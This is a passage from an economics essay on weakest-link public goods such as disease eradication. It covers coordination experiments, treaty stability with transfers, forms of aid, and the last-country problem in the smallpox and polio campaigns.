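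A milder rule may therefore solve one problem but bring back free riding. Under the strict minimum, two similar countries that trust each other can settle on 4 and stay there. Under the milder rule, each would cut back from 4 even if it were certain that the other would not, because it would save the full cost and lose only part of the benefit.

The single equilibrium also depends on countries being able to adjust their efforts gradually. In Arce and Sandler's 2001 article, two players can contribute only 0, 1 or 2 units each. Their first weaker-link example has seven equilibria, but in every one some player would do equally well by contributing a different amount. In their second example, returns diminish more sharply and there are two equilibria, each with one player contributing one unit and the other nothing. Both would be better off if each contributed two, but then either could gain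 by dropping to one. Countries often face similar all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a network of laboratories, so the number of stable outcomes can't be determined from theory alone.

### Why real cases may be milder

Geography can make the defence less dependent on the weakest country. Arce and Sandler mention in their monograph that a mountain range can limit the spread of a pest. A poorly defended country also endangers others less if it has few visitors than if it is a travel hub, so a realistic formula would give more weight to countries with more foreign contacts. Arce and Sandler treat limiting the spread of AIDS as a weighted sum for a similar reason, since sexual behaviour and the success of education differ between regions. They class keeping out agricultural pests as weakest-link, but add that one country's neglect could make its neighbours' efforts meaningless "unless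 shared borders are additionally monitored". Like the inland dyke, such monitoring could protect a country when its neighbour's defence fails.

Vaccines also protect the people who receive them. In the ten-country example, the 91.5% of people who are immune to polio are safe from it even if the virus is still circulating. Economists call an activity with both private and public benefits a joint product. Arce and Sandler argue that the larger the private share of the benefits, the closer countries will come to the ideal amount of the activity without any agreement, because a country can get the private benefits only by doing the work itself.

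An exception can arise when too few children receive a vaccine. The disease may then circulate more slowly without disappearing, so some people who would have caught it in childhood catch it as adults instead. According to the monograph, this can increase the burden of disease among adults. A half-finished programme could therefore do harm if the disease is more dangerous in adults.

For COVID-19, direct protection matters more than eradication. New strains evaded earlier immunity and people who had recovered caught the virus again, so *COVID-19 Activities* considers eradication unlikely. High vaccination rates still reduced serious illness, and a country could get much of that benefit on its own. The paper nevertheless classes vaccination as a weakest-link activity, partly because new strains are "disproportionately influenced" by the countries with the lowest vaccination rates. Disproportionate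 influence fits a weaker-link activity better than one that depends only on the lowest rate.

Targeted containment can also make up for low coverage. With 60% of people immune to polio, R is 2.4. Health workers may prevent some of the remaining infections if they find cases quickly and isolate them or vaccinate the people around them. Preventing 60% of these infections would bring R down to 0.96, and the outbreak would die out with coverage far below the 83% needed without containment. Preventing half would leave R at 1.2, and the outbreak would grow. The weakest country is therefore the one least able to hold R below one with all its methods combined, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest vaccination coverage.

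### How an invention can raise the minimum

A best-shot good can make it easier for the weakest country to do its part. Many vaccines have to stay cold until somebody uses them, which is difficult where electricity is unreliable and the nearest clinic is a day's walk away. A vaccine that tolerates heat removes much of that difficulty, and once one laboratory has invented it, every country can use it.

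Suppose a country has a million children and $6 million to spend on vaccinating them. At $10 a child, it reaches 60%. If a heat-stable vaccine reduces the cost to $7, it reaches 86%, which is enough to stop polio if the vaccine always works. If the vaccine works in only 95% of children, about 81% become immune, just below the critical level. At $6.50 a child, coverage rises to 92% and immunity to about 88%. So a slightly less effective vaccine can be the better choice if it is cheap enough to deliver. *COVID-19 Activities* similarly notes that some less effective COVID-19 vaccines could suit developing countries better because they did not need such cold storage.

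The invention changes what the weakest country can afford, but the minimum rule still applies. It will help much less where the obstacle is war or distrust of vaccinators. Somebody also has to make and deliver the doses, and companies may not develop the vaccine at all if its main users are poor. The economist Michael Kremer, also writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, suggests that donors could promise to buy such a product if anyone develops it.

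### Which claims need the strict minimum?

One country can prevent all the others from succeeding at eradication, where the minimum rule is close to literally true, but this isn't so for most of the other tasks. Spending above the weakest country's level is wasted only if the strict minimum rule holds and the spending brings no private benefit.

The more hopeful claim, that similar countries will reach the best outcome if they trust one another to contribute, also assumes that the weakest country's effort alone sets the level of protection. In the weaker form, where other countries' efforts also count, they have a reason to free-ride, and a treaty may have to do more than reassure them.

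Under the harmonic mean, there is still a case for helping the weakest country, but it is weaker and depends on cost. One more point of coverage in the tenth country is worth 2.5 points elsewhere, so if a civil war makes that point five times as expensive, the money will do more good in one of the other nine. Under the strict minimum, spending in the other nine would never do more good, whatever the price. Donors to polio eradication therefore have reason to keep paying for the last district even when each child there costs many times the usual amount to vaccinate. For surveillance, or for controlling a disease that will not be eradicated, they should first compare costs between countries.

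## If every country gains, why might they still fail to coordinate?

Under the strict minimum rule, similar countries that trust one another have no reason to free-ride. But when experimenters put people in this position with real money at stake, groups of four or more usually ended up near the worst available outcome.

Identical countries all have the same stand-alone level, which is the defence each would choose if only its own costs and benefits counted. As in the earlier two-country example, every common level of defence up to the stand-alone level is an equilibrium, and the stand-alone level is the best of these for every country.

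To reach the best outcome, countries need only coordinate, which means settling together on an outcome that each then wants to keep. (Countries with different stand-alone levels may also need to cooperate, meaning that some do more than self-interest would sustain.) But unlike a country that builds nothing, a country that builds to the highest level relies on every other country to do the same.

### The minimum-effort game

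Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied this problem in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, using a game that many later experimenters have copied. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without knowing what the others will pick. The number can stand for the strength of a country's defence. A player earns 60 US cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number.

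| Own number | Lowest other number is 7 | Lowest other number is 4 | Lowest other number is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 130 | 70 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If everybody chooses 7, each player earns 130. Choosing 1 earns 70 for certain, while choosing 7 earns only 10 if somebody else chooses 1. So if the others will each choose either 7 or 1, a player who chooses 7 earns either 60 more or 60 less than by choosing 1. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least an even chance that all the others choose 7. A middle number doesn't avoid the problem, because its expected payoff always lies between those of 7 and 1.

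An even chance that all the others choose 7 becomes harder to reach as the group grows. Suppose each other player independently chooses 7 with 95% probability and 1 otherwise. In a group of eight, all seven others choose 7 about 70% of the time, so choosing 7 is worth 10 + 120 × 0.70, or about 94. In a group of sixteen, the chance falls to 46% and choosing 7 is worth about 66, less than the safe 70.

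| Group size | Value of choosing 7 if each other player is 95% likely to | Likelihood at which choosing 7 is worth the safe 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 124 | 50% |
| 8 | 94 | 90.6% |
| 16 | 66 | 95.5% |
| 24 | 47 | 97.0% |
| 195 | 10 | 99.6% |

The last row uses roughly the number of countries in the world. It probably overstates the difficulty somewhat, since countries' failures may not be independent. If countries tend to fail in the same years, for example because of a worldwide recession, there will be more years in which none of them fails.

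### What the players did

*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the original sessions. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played ten rounds without talking to one another, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest number chosen. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1.

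The students seem to have understood the game. In some sessions the experimenters next removed the charge of 10 cents per step, so that choosing 7 could never pay less than choosing a lower number. 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the charge, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Seeing the whole group choose high numbers had not given the students enough confidence to keep doing so once it was risky again.

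Some of the same students also played in pairs. When the same two people stayed together, 90% of players reached 7 within seven rounds. Choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

Playing in pairs also helps to explain why Harrison and Hirshleifer had found more encouraging results a year earlier. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, point out that the 1989 experiments used two players, and that groups of three also tend to do fairly well but larger groups do not. Harrison and Hirshleifer got their strongest results when one player moved first and the other could see the choice. A second player who sees a 7 earns most by matching it, so a first player who realises this can choose 7 safely. When both players moved at once, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

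Later experiments have mostly confirmed the gloomier result. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) reports that when groups of eight played with the Van Huyck payoffs, the average number fell below 2 and the lowest number quickly approached 1. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) tested whether more time would help. In an earlier experiment, five out of six groups had reached the best outcome over 90 rounds, but only one out of six had over ten rounds. In the 2023 study, which ran 78 groups of four in Copenhagen, only 3 of the 38 groups that played ten rounds reached the best outcome, and only 4 of the 40 that played fifty. Multiplying the stakes by five made no difference either. The payoffs in this study were less generous, however. Each step cost two thirds of what it could bring in, rather than half, so a player needed a two-thirds chance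 that the other three would all choose 7 to make choosing 7 worthwhile.

### Small mistakes

If everyone prefers the outcome at 7 and can see that everyone else does too, why does anyone choose 1? Caparrós and Finus explain it with a model called quantal response equilibrium. Players in this model usually choose what pays best but sometimes make mistakes, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. They also know that the others make mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing the number k is

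P(k) = exp(λπₖ) / [exp(λπ₁) + ... + exp(λπ₇)]

where πₖ is the expected payoff from choosing k, given how the others behave. The parameter λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to never making a mistake.

If everyone in a group of eight chooses at random, the chance that none of a player's seven partners picks 1 is (6/7)⁷, or 34%. Choosing 2 pays 80 in that case and 60 otherwise, for an average of about 67, which is less than the safe 70 from choosing 1. Choosing 4 pays 49 on average, and choosing 7 pays 19. Players who are even slightly sensitive to payoffs will therefore lean towards 1, which makes every higher number riskier and leads them to lean further. According to Caparrós and Finus, the model's predicted probability of choosing 1 with these payoffs is more than 99%, even at very low values of λ.

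With one random partner instead of seven, the best choice is 4, worth about 83, while 1 and 7 are each worth 70. Players therefore have no strong reason to move up or down, which fits how the Texas students' choices drifted when their partners kept changing. It doesn't explain why fixed pairs climbed to 7. Crawford suggests that those players were also thinking about how their choices would affect their partner's later ones. A player in a pair can risk choosing 7 for a few rounds to show a partner that it is safe, but in a group of sixteen the other fourteen would all have to respond as well.

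### What raised the minimum

Letting players shut out low contributors had the largest effect. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports experiments with groups of 8 and 24 who played thirty rounds with the Van Huyck payoffs. In half of the treatments, players also chose whom to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed, and each player's result depended on the lowest number chosen among the people they interacted with. Shutting people out reduced a player's own earnings in proportion to the number of partners lost.

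In groups of eight with no choice of partners, the average number was 4.00 and the average minimum was 2.93, though three of these eight groups held 7 for a dozen rounds. With a choice of partners, the averages rose to 6.85 and 6.27, and nine groups out of ten reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Groups of 24 reached the best outcome only when they could choose partners.

Players who chose high numbers mainly excluded those who chose lower ones. They broke off contact with their lowest-choosing partner in 38.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for partners who had contributed at least as much as they had. Most excluded low contributors then raised their number and asked to be let back in. About half of the exclusions reduced the excluder's own earnings in the short run. By the tenth round hardly anyone was excluded, because nearly everyone was choosing 7. *Efficient coordination in weakest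 link games* (2016), the published version, adds that choosing partners helped even when exclusion did no material harm to the person excluded.

In this experiment, excluding C fully protected A from C's low number, even if both still interacted with B. But a virus could travel from C to A through B. Riedl and colleagues reply that this is unlikely if careful countries keep contact only with other careful countries, but that is a much more demanding policy than closing one border. Caparrós and Finus also doubt that travel restrictions can work for long in a closely connected world. The experiment does show that the threat of exclusion can change behaviour quickly if low contributors are able to contribute more, as all of these players were.

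Higher rewards can help too. *When and Why?*, a survey of this research by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes experiments in which the economists Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff for the best outcome but not for the worst. More groups then coordinated on high numbers. According to Cartwright and colleagues, even a temporary bonus reduces coordination failure afterwards.

With the Van Huyck payoffs, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is more than one half, which is the cost of a step (10) divided by its benefit (20). If a bonus doubles the benefit to 40, the required chance falls to a quarter, so the players in the group of sixteen who are each 95% reliable can profitably choose 7. Halving the cost would also lower the required chance to a quarter. A cheaper vaccine may therefore save a weak country money and reduce how much every country has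 to trust the others.

The evidence on whether communication helps is mixed. Devetag and Ortmann report that players often reached good outcomes when they sent simple messages announcing what they intended to choose. Asking people to pay for the right to play worked very well, perhaps because nobody would pay for a place and then choose a number that guaranteed a loss. Advice was less reliable in one set of experiments, where each group passed advice to the next over as many as nine generations. Gärtner and colleagues note that most of these groups still failed to coordinate efficiently, except in a treatment where the experimenters manipulated the advice.

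Leading by example also had limited success. Cartwright and colleagues let one player in a group of four choose publicly before the rest, though a leader who chose 7 still had to trust the other three. Some groups did much better as a result, but most remained inefficient, and the researchers blame the leaders more than the followers.

Starting small seems more promising. Riedl and colleagues cite experiments by Weber in which groups began with a few players and gradually added newcomers. These groups, of up to nine players, reliably stayed above the lowest number but rarely stayed at the highest. Devetag and Ortmann add that it helps if newcomers know the group's history.

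### Agreements by unanimity

Governments often prefer to sign an agreement. Caparrós, Blanco and colleagues tested a simple version of such an agreement in *Team Formation in Coordination Games with Fixed Neighborhoods*, where players could form a team but could not stop outsiders from affecting the result. As Caparrós and Finus describe it, players first announced whether they wanted to join. Those who did then had to confirm, and if any of them refused, the team dissolved. Each member of a confirmed team then proposed a number, and the lowest proposal automatically applied to the whole team, while outsiders chose their own numbers.

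If everybody joins the team, proposing 7 carries no risk. If one member proposes 7 and another proposes 3, the first pays for only 3. In the original game, the first would have paid for 7 and received the benefit of 3. The players always started teams and confirmed them 90% of the time. Minimum numbers were typically between 4 and 7, well above those in groups without teams, but the groups did not settle fully on 7. Teams also reverse the effect of rationality in the quantal response model, so players who are sufficiently sensitive to payoffs join and choose 7.

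Caparrós and Finus conclude that the need for consensus, which people often regard as an obstacle in international bodies, can be an advantage here. Barbieri and Malueg reach a similar theoretical conclusion for players who know only their own costs. In their scheme, all players report their costs and then contribute the amount that suits the player with the highest cost. Nobody gains by lying, and each player does at least as well as in any outcome they would reach without the scheme. But the reports have to be precise. If players can only signal that their costs are broadly high or low, honest messages are not an equilibrium.

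In the experimental agreement, members paid only after the lowest proposal was known. Real agreements often lack this feature. A country that has already built its clinics and trained its vaccinators can't get the money back when another country falls short. An agreement comes closer to the experiment if members spend in stages, starting each stage only after every member has completed the previous one.

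### Interdependent security

In a related model without the minimum rule, everyone can also end up unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) begins with airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags removes only the risk from those bags. It can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline that failed to screen it.

Suppose there are 20 members, and each unprotected member has a 10% chance of a home-grown disaster that would cause it a loss of 1,000. Each unprotected member also creates a separate 5% risk of the same loss for every other member. A member can suffer the loss only once. If m other members are unprotected, a member escapes harm from all of them with probability 0.95ᵐ. Protecting itself raises its chance of avoiding the loss from 0.9 × 0.95ᵐ to 0.95ᵐ, so protection is worth 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.95ᵐ, or 100 × 0.95ᵐ.

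| Other members that protect themselves | Value of protection to one more member |
|---|---|
| 19 | 100 |
| 15 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 63.0 |
| 9 | 59.9 |
| 0 | 37.7 |

Protection is worth less to a member when others don't protect themselves, because it may well suffer the loss anyway. If protection costs 60, it is worthwhile only if at least 10 of the 19 other members also protect themselves. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which every member protects itself and one in which none does. In the first, each member pays 60 and faces no risk, while in the second, each has a 66% chance of the disaster and an expected loss of 660.

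The group can also tip from the bad outcome to the good one. A sponsor could approach members one at a time, offering each just enough to make protection worthwhile given how many have already adopted it. The first member needs about 22 and the tenth less than 1. After these ten payments, which total about 120, the other ten members will protect themselves at their own expense, and all twenty will want to continue. The total gain is about 12,000. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, work out the conditions for such tipping and show that the smallest coalition able to cause it is also the cheapest.

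Whether one unprotected member deters the others from protecting themselves depends on the cost of protection. At a cost of 30, every member would protect itself whatever the others did. At 60, several members could go unprotected before protection stopped being worthwhile for the rest. At 97, a single unprotected member would reduce the value of protection to 95 and make it unprofitable for everybody else, which is close to the minimum rule.

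The model suits accidental releases from laboratories better than it suits vaccination. A country's laboratory rules prevent leaks at home but do not protect it from a pathogen that escapes abroad. A vaccine protects people from infections wherever they come from, so careless neighbours make it more valuable. An early version, Kunreuther and Heal (2002), accordingly lists vaccination among problems with a different structure, although the later article on tipping uses it as an example. The early version also concludes that getting members to adopt protection may take regulation, taxes or a coordinating body such as an industry association.

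### From students to governments

Devetag and Ortmann are more hopeful than most about the experiments. They argue that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because the changes that improve results also make the experiments more realistic. Governments can talk to one another, watch what others do and deal with the same partners for decades, whereas the Texas students could only play repeatedly. Governments are also organisations, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups acting as single players did better than individuals.

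The strict payoffs may also exaggerate the risk, because they leave out the private benefits of vaccination. If those benefits raised the payoff for choosing 7 from 10 to 60 when somebody else chose 1, a one-in-seven chance that all the others would choose 7 would be enough to justify choosing 7.

But these arguments are only partly reassuring. With 195 countries, even that one-in-seven chance requires each of the others to be about 99% reliable. The largest groups Riedl and colleagues tested had 24 members, mostly business and economics students in Maastricht. Devetag and Ortmann themselves say researchers have paid little attention to whether results carry over to the world outside the laboratory. European governments could talk to one another, yet they still restricted exports of medical equipment to each other at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Caparrós and Finus point out.

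The experiments are probably most informative about governments that could raise their defences but hesitate because they doubt that others will. They provide good evidence that shared interests alone won't overcome such doubts in a large group, and fairly good evidence that exclusion or a unanimous agreement can. They are much less informative about a government that has lost control of a province or cannot pay its health workers, because every student could choose 7 just by entering it. None of the experiments tested what happens when a player wants to contribute more and can't.

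## When does a country gain by remaining the weak link?

The students in the minimum-effort experiments all had the same payoffs, so none of them could gain by holding the group back. Countries, however, differ in how much protection is worth to them and how much it costs. A country that needs little protection, or finds it expensive, may lose by rising to the level that would be best for all countries together, and so have good reason to remain the weak link however much it trusts the others.

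### The lowest stand-alone level acts as a veto

Suppose again that building defences to level q costs q²/2, and that a unit of common protection is worth 2 to country A and 8 to country B. A's stand-alone level is 2, because any further unit would cost it more than the 2 it gains. B's is 8 by the same reasoning. Under the strict minimum rule, both countries build to 2 in the best equilibrium. Caparrós and Finus describe the country with the lowest stand-alone level as having a veto, since the others cannot force it to build higher and whatever they build above its level is wasted.

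The best level for the pair is 5, where one more unit is worth 10 to them together and costs each 5.

| | Net benefit at level 2 | Net benefit at level 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| Country B | 14 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| Both | 16 | 25 | +9 |

Any transfer from B to A of more than 4.5 and less than 13.5 therefore leaves both better off, provided that A must reach 5 to receive it. If B paid unconditionally, A would keep the money and stay at 2, because in this example the money changes neither A's benefit from protection nor its cost.

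B could also pay by the unit. If B offered 3 for each unit above 2, it would be worthwhile for A to build to 5. B would pay 9 in all, and each country would end up 4.5 better off. But if B chooses the rate, it does better to offer only 2 per unit, and A then stops at 4. The higher rate would bring one more unit of protection, but B would also have to pay that rate for the units A would have built at the lower one.

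Lowering A's costs would help both countries without any bargain. If a new vaccine halved A's costs, A's stand-alone level would rise from 2 to 4. A would gain 2 and B would gain 10. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, find that lowering one party's likely costs also benefits all parties when each knows only its own costs.

### Barrett's last country

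A and B fail to reach 5 because they differ, but in Barrett's 2003 model of eradication, identical countries can fail too. Each country weighs the cost of vaccinating people against the cost of infections. An unvaccinated person's risk depends on how many people lack immunity at home and abroad, with each number weighted by how easily the disease crosses borders. When other countries vaccinate more, fewer infections arrive from abroad, so a country has less reason to vaccinate. Hirshleifer's islanders, by contrast, each have more reason to build when the others build higher.

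Suppose that half of a country's risk comes from abroad. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, that half disappears, even though the country has not vaccinated anyone extra. The country could now end the disease worldwide by eliminating it at home, and all the others could then stop vaccinating. But it counts only its own savings. Say that elimination would cost it $100 million and save it $3 million a year permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that saving is worth $60 million today, so the country declines. If the other countries would together have saved $50 million a year, they lose $1 billion in present value.

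Barrett concludes that "coordination will not always suffice". It suffices if the last country's own future savings, discounted to the present, at least cover its cost of reaching critical coverage, since each country then needs only assurance that the others will finish. Coordination is not enough when the last country would save less than its cost, even though all countries together would save more than the total cost. This can happen even though the countries are identical, because a country that holds out still benefits from the immunity of the others.

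In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett describes two more situations in which the last country poses no such problem. In one, eradication would cost the world more than it is worth, so nobody should attempt it. In the other, elimination is so valuable that every country would do it alone.

Barrett calls the model static, meaning it does not track the build-up of susceptible people between epidemics. It also has no stable outcome in which some countries eliminate a disease and others do not, yet rich countries had eliminated smallpox while it was still killing people in poor ones. The last-country argument holds despite these simplifications, because it requires only that most of the benefit go to other countries. How often the problem arises depends on real differences between countries, which the model does not include.

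### Can a treaty buy off the veto?

With more than two countries, the bargain between A and B becomes a treaty. Caparrós and Finus (2016) model this in two stages in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose the level of provision that is best for them jointly, each outsider chooses its own, and every country gets the lowest level chosen. A treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

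Without transfers, no treaty that raises protection is stable. Such a treaty must include the country with the lowest stand-alone level of protection and would push that country above the level it prefers, so the country does better by leaving.

With transfers, the strong members can compensate the weak ones. "Strong" here means wanting a high level of protection, which is not quite the same as being rich. The treaty holds together if the strong members would lose more by leaving than the weak members would gain by leaving. A treaty between two countries with different stand-alone levels always meets this condition, because if either leaves, both return to their stand-alone levels. In a larger treaty, a strong member may be able to leave while the rest continue without it.

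The table below applies the model to groups of four countries with the same cost formula as before. In each group a unit of protection is worth 5 on average, so the best joint level is always 5.

| Value of a unit to each country | Level without a treaty | Joint gain from a treaty of all four | What weak members would gain by leaving | What strong members would lose by leaving | Stable with transfers? |
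|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 11 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| 1, 5, 7, 7 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 3.1 | No |
| 1, 3, 3, 13 | 1 | 32 | 12 | 24.9 | Yes |

In the first group, if the strong country left, none of the others would want a level above 3, so the strong country pays the other three to stay. In the second group, the two strong countries each value protection at 7 and would each gain 16 from moving to level 5. But if one of them left, the other three countries would still build to about 4.3, so the one that left would lose only about 1.6. The two strong countries won't pay the 8 that the weakest one needs, because each prefers to leave that to the other.

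This is why Caparrós and Finus find that having one or a few strong countries among many weak ones favours stability. They also find that the treaties easiest to stabilise tend to bring the smallest gains. When the weakest country is not far below the rest, as in the first group, it needs little compensation, but raising its level also does less good. The third group is an exception, because one very strong country holds together a treaty with a large gain.

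In their article on the coronavirus pandemic, Caparrós and Finus infer that a treaty between rich and poor countries could well be stable, and that a treaty within the European Union might be harder to sustain because its members are more alike. They did not estimate how much any country would actually provide on its own. They also assume that members do what the treaty requires, so their model explains why a weak country would join but not why it would build the clinics after receiving the money.

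In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the other members keep the treaty going when one leaves, which is the mildest possible punishment. If the treaty in the second group dissolved as soon as anyone left, transfers could make all four countries better off than they would be without a treaty. The team experiments had a similar rule, under which one refusal to confirm dissolved the team. But governments might not believe such a threat, because the three remaining countries would still gain by continuing the treaty.

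### Money or help in kind

A rich country can give a poor one money, or send it vaccine and staff. Economists have traditionally preferred money, according to a survey by Currie and Gahvari, because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. But the rich country is also buying protection for itself, so it cares what the poor country does with the money.

In a theoretical article, Vicary and Sandler (2002) compared giving money with giving help in kind for weakest-link goods. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) summarises their finding that money may leave both countries better off if they are equally efficient at producing protection. Caparrós and Finus note in their review of this research that the case for money is stronger still if the recipient can produce protection more cheaply. A country that can hire ten local vaccinators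 for the price of one foreign one would get more protection from the money. But if the recipient lacks skills that the donor has, money may buy very little.

Help in kind can also raise the minimum, because B's contribution to A's defences adds to A's own. This changes the aggregation technology within A to something like summation, although the world's protection still depends on the place with the lowest total.

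Lei and colleagues use a model in which money can raise protection even without conditions, because a richer country wants to spend more on everything, including defence. Suppose that two countries have 12 units of wealth between them, and that each would ideally spend half of its wealth on protection. The rich country gives whatever amount is best for itself. The model then leads to these outcomes:

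| Poor country's initial wealth | Form of help | Amount given | Level of protection | Poor country's other spending | Rich country's other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Money or in kind | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | Money | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | In kind | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 5.5 |

When the poor country starts with 3, it makes no difference whether help comes as money or vaccine, because if the rich country sends vaccine worth 1, the poor country spends 1 less of its own on vaccine than it would have after a gift of money. When the poor country starts with only 1, it has too little spending of its own to cut. It leaves all the defence to the rich country, which then buys more protection than the poor country would have bought with a gift of money. In this case the rich country is better off sending vaccine, and the poor country would rather have the money.

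Lei and colleagues tested the theory on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in pairs for thirty rounds. In one version the richer player had 6.25 units and the poorer 3.75, and in the other they had 8.25 and 1.75. The researchers chose payoffs for which the theory predicted the same outcome in both versions, whichever form of help was available. But money led to more protection when the gap was small, and help in kind led to more when it was large. When the richer players could choose, they preferred to give in kind, even when that was not in their interest. The groups were small, with 10 to 18 pairs in each of the main comparisons, and protection was generally below the predicted level. Still, the results suggest that donors should not treat money and supplies as interchangeable, especially when the recipient is very poor.

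### Which donor pays?

If several rich countries would benefit from stronger defences in A, each would prefer that another one pay. Suppose that A wants a payment of 5 to raise its level from 2 to 5, and that several countries would each gain 13.5, as B does. Any of them would pay the whole amount if it knew that nobody else would. If they decide separately and nothing singles out one of them to pay, the natural equilibrium is for each to pay with the same probability, set so that paying and waiting are equally attractive. The chance that nobody pays is then 14% with two possible donors, 27% with four and 33% with ten. Adding possible donors therefore increases the total benefit of helping A but makes A less likely to get any help.

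Governments can talk to one another, so this calculation probably exaggerates the problem, but the problem does occur in practice. Barrett estimates that smallpox eradication was worth about $5 billion to the United States, roughly fifty times what all international donors together spent on it. The United States would have gained even by paying the whole sum itself, yet the campaign was short of money. Barrett suggests that the US government may have hoped others would pay, and thought it fair that they should, since they would benefit too. He also suggests that the gain, though large for the country as a whole, was spread so thinly among its citizens that no group had much reason to lobby for the campaign.

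In most cases no single donor gains enough to pay for everything, which makes free riding harder to overcome. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, report that earlier research mostly found it hard to persuade donors to take part, except in unusual circumstances.

A donor's willingness to pay also depends on whether the money would reduce a disease or eradicate it. Barrett argues that a rich country that has eliminated measles gains nothing directly by helping a poor country to have fewer cases, so paying for that would be charity, whereas paying for eradication is an investment because the rich country can eventually stop vaccinating. "Nothing" seems a little too strong, since imported cases cost money to contain and may spread where local immunity is low. But preventing them saves much less than ending vaccination would, and donors may well lose interest in a country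 that can reduce a disease but has no prospect of eliminating it.

Kanbur and Sandler propose that rich countries put some of their aid into a common pool and spend the rest on international public goods. The pool would support the general budgets of countries with good policies. The spending on public goods matters more here, because a country with a corrupt or collapsing government might not qualify for the pool and might also be the weakest link.

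### Aid that rewards low effort

In Lei and colleagues' model, the rich country gives a poor country that starts with 1 unit of wealth just enough to reach the same position as one that starts with 3. This gives the poor country a safety net, but it doesn't benefit from growing richer until it owns more than a third of the total wealth, because each unit it gains reduces the gift by one unit.

The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A column published by VoxEU illustrates it with the example of people who receive benefits as long as they are poor. If they invest in earning more, they bear the cost and lose the benefits. The government would like to threaten to stop supporting anyone who doesn't invest, but the recipients know it would not carry out the threat.

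Country A can end up with the same protection whether or not it builds its own defences, if country B is willing to add to them directly. B must pay for each extra unit of protection both at home and in A, so it continues until the next unit would cost it 4 in each place, which brings protection to 4. If A has already built to 2, B pays 6 for the work in A. If A has built nothing, B pays 8, and protection still reaches 4.

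| | A builds to 2 first | A builds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Final level of protection | 4 | 4 |
| Net benefit to A | 6 | 8 |
| Net benefit to B | 18 | 16 |

A gains 2 by doing nothing. B would like to refuse any help until A has built to 2, but if A still doesn't build, B gets no protection. Helping still gives B a net benefit of 16, so it helps.

Paying only for results avoids this problem, since A gets nothing until it has built something. But the payment then depends on the baseline. In the earlier bargain, B paid 3 for each unit above 2. If A first let its defences fall to 1 and B accepted that as the new baseline, B would pay for four units instead of three, and so pay 3 more. A country can also exaggerate its costs or claim to care less about the threat than it does. Arce and Sandler mention such misrepresentation as one of the difficulties that arise once parties differ, but they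 don't analyse it. Barbieri and Malueg devised a reporting scheme that gives nobody a reason to lie, but it involves no compensation.

A country can exploit this only to a limited extent. Polio paralyses the country's own children first, so a government that neglects vaccination in the hope of a better offer exposes them to that harm while it waits. The temptation to hold out is greatest where most of the harm falls abroad.

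### Cannot, will not, or does not benefit enough

Three countries may have the same low vaccination coverage for different reasons. India, for example, had a strong incentive to eliminate smallpox. Barrett puts the benefit to India at about $150 million a year, roughly the same as for the United States, and the extra cost of elimination at only about $17 million. India had tried and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. A country in this position needs skilled staff more than persuasion, and a reward for results may be useless if it cannot produce them.

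Ethiopia is closer to country A. Klepac and colleagues point out that the smallpox circulating there was a mild form and that famine was a much bigger problem. Even a competent government might reasonably have put its doctors to other work. Such a country needs compensation, or a programme cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to that country alone. Donors could also pay for something the country values more, such as famine relief, on condition that the vaccination goes ahead.

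A third kind of country could raise its defences and would gain by doing so, but holds back because it doubts that others will do their part or because it expects a better offer. If it doubts the others, assurance that they will act may be enough. If it is waiting for a better offer, giving it more money would make the problem worse if other countries learned that they could get more by waiting too.

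*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review, says that the last-country problem calls for incentives or disincentives aimed at "the recalcitrant country". That would be wrong for a country like India, which was not recalcitrant. Donors can't easily tell the three kinds apart, since a country holding out for more money has reason to say it can't afford the work. A government's past spending is better evidence than what it says. India paid for its own attempt before the international campaign began, which a country waiting for a better offer would be unlikely to do.

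## What did smallpox and polio campaigns need to reach the last country?

Countries have eradicated one human disease, smallpox, and have spent nearly four decades trying to eradicate another, polio. In both campaigns, most countries eliminated the disease early and a few did not, so success came to depend on how well outsiders could help, persuade or work around those few.

### A cheap campaign that was short of money

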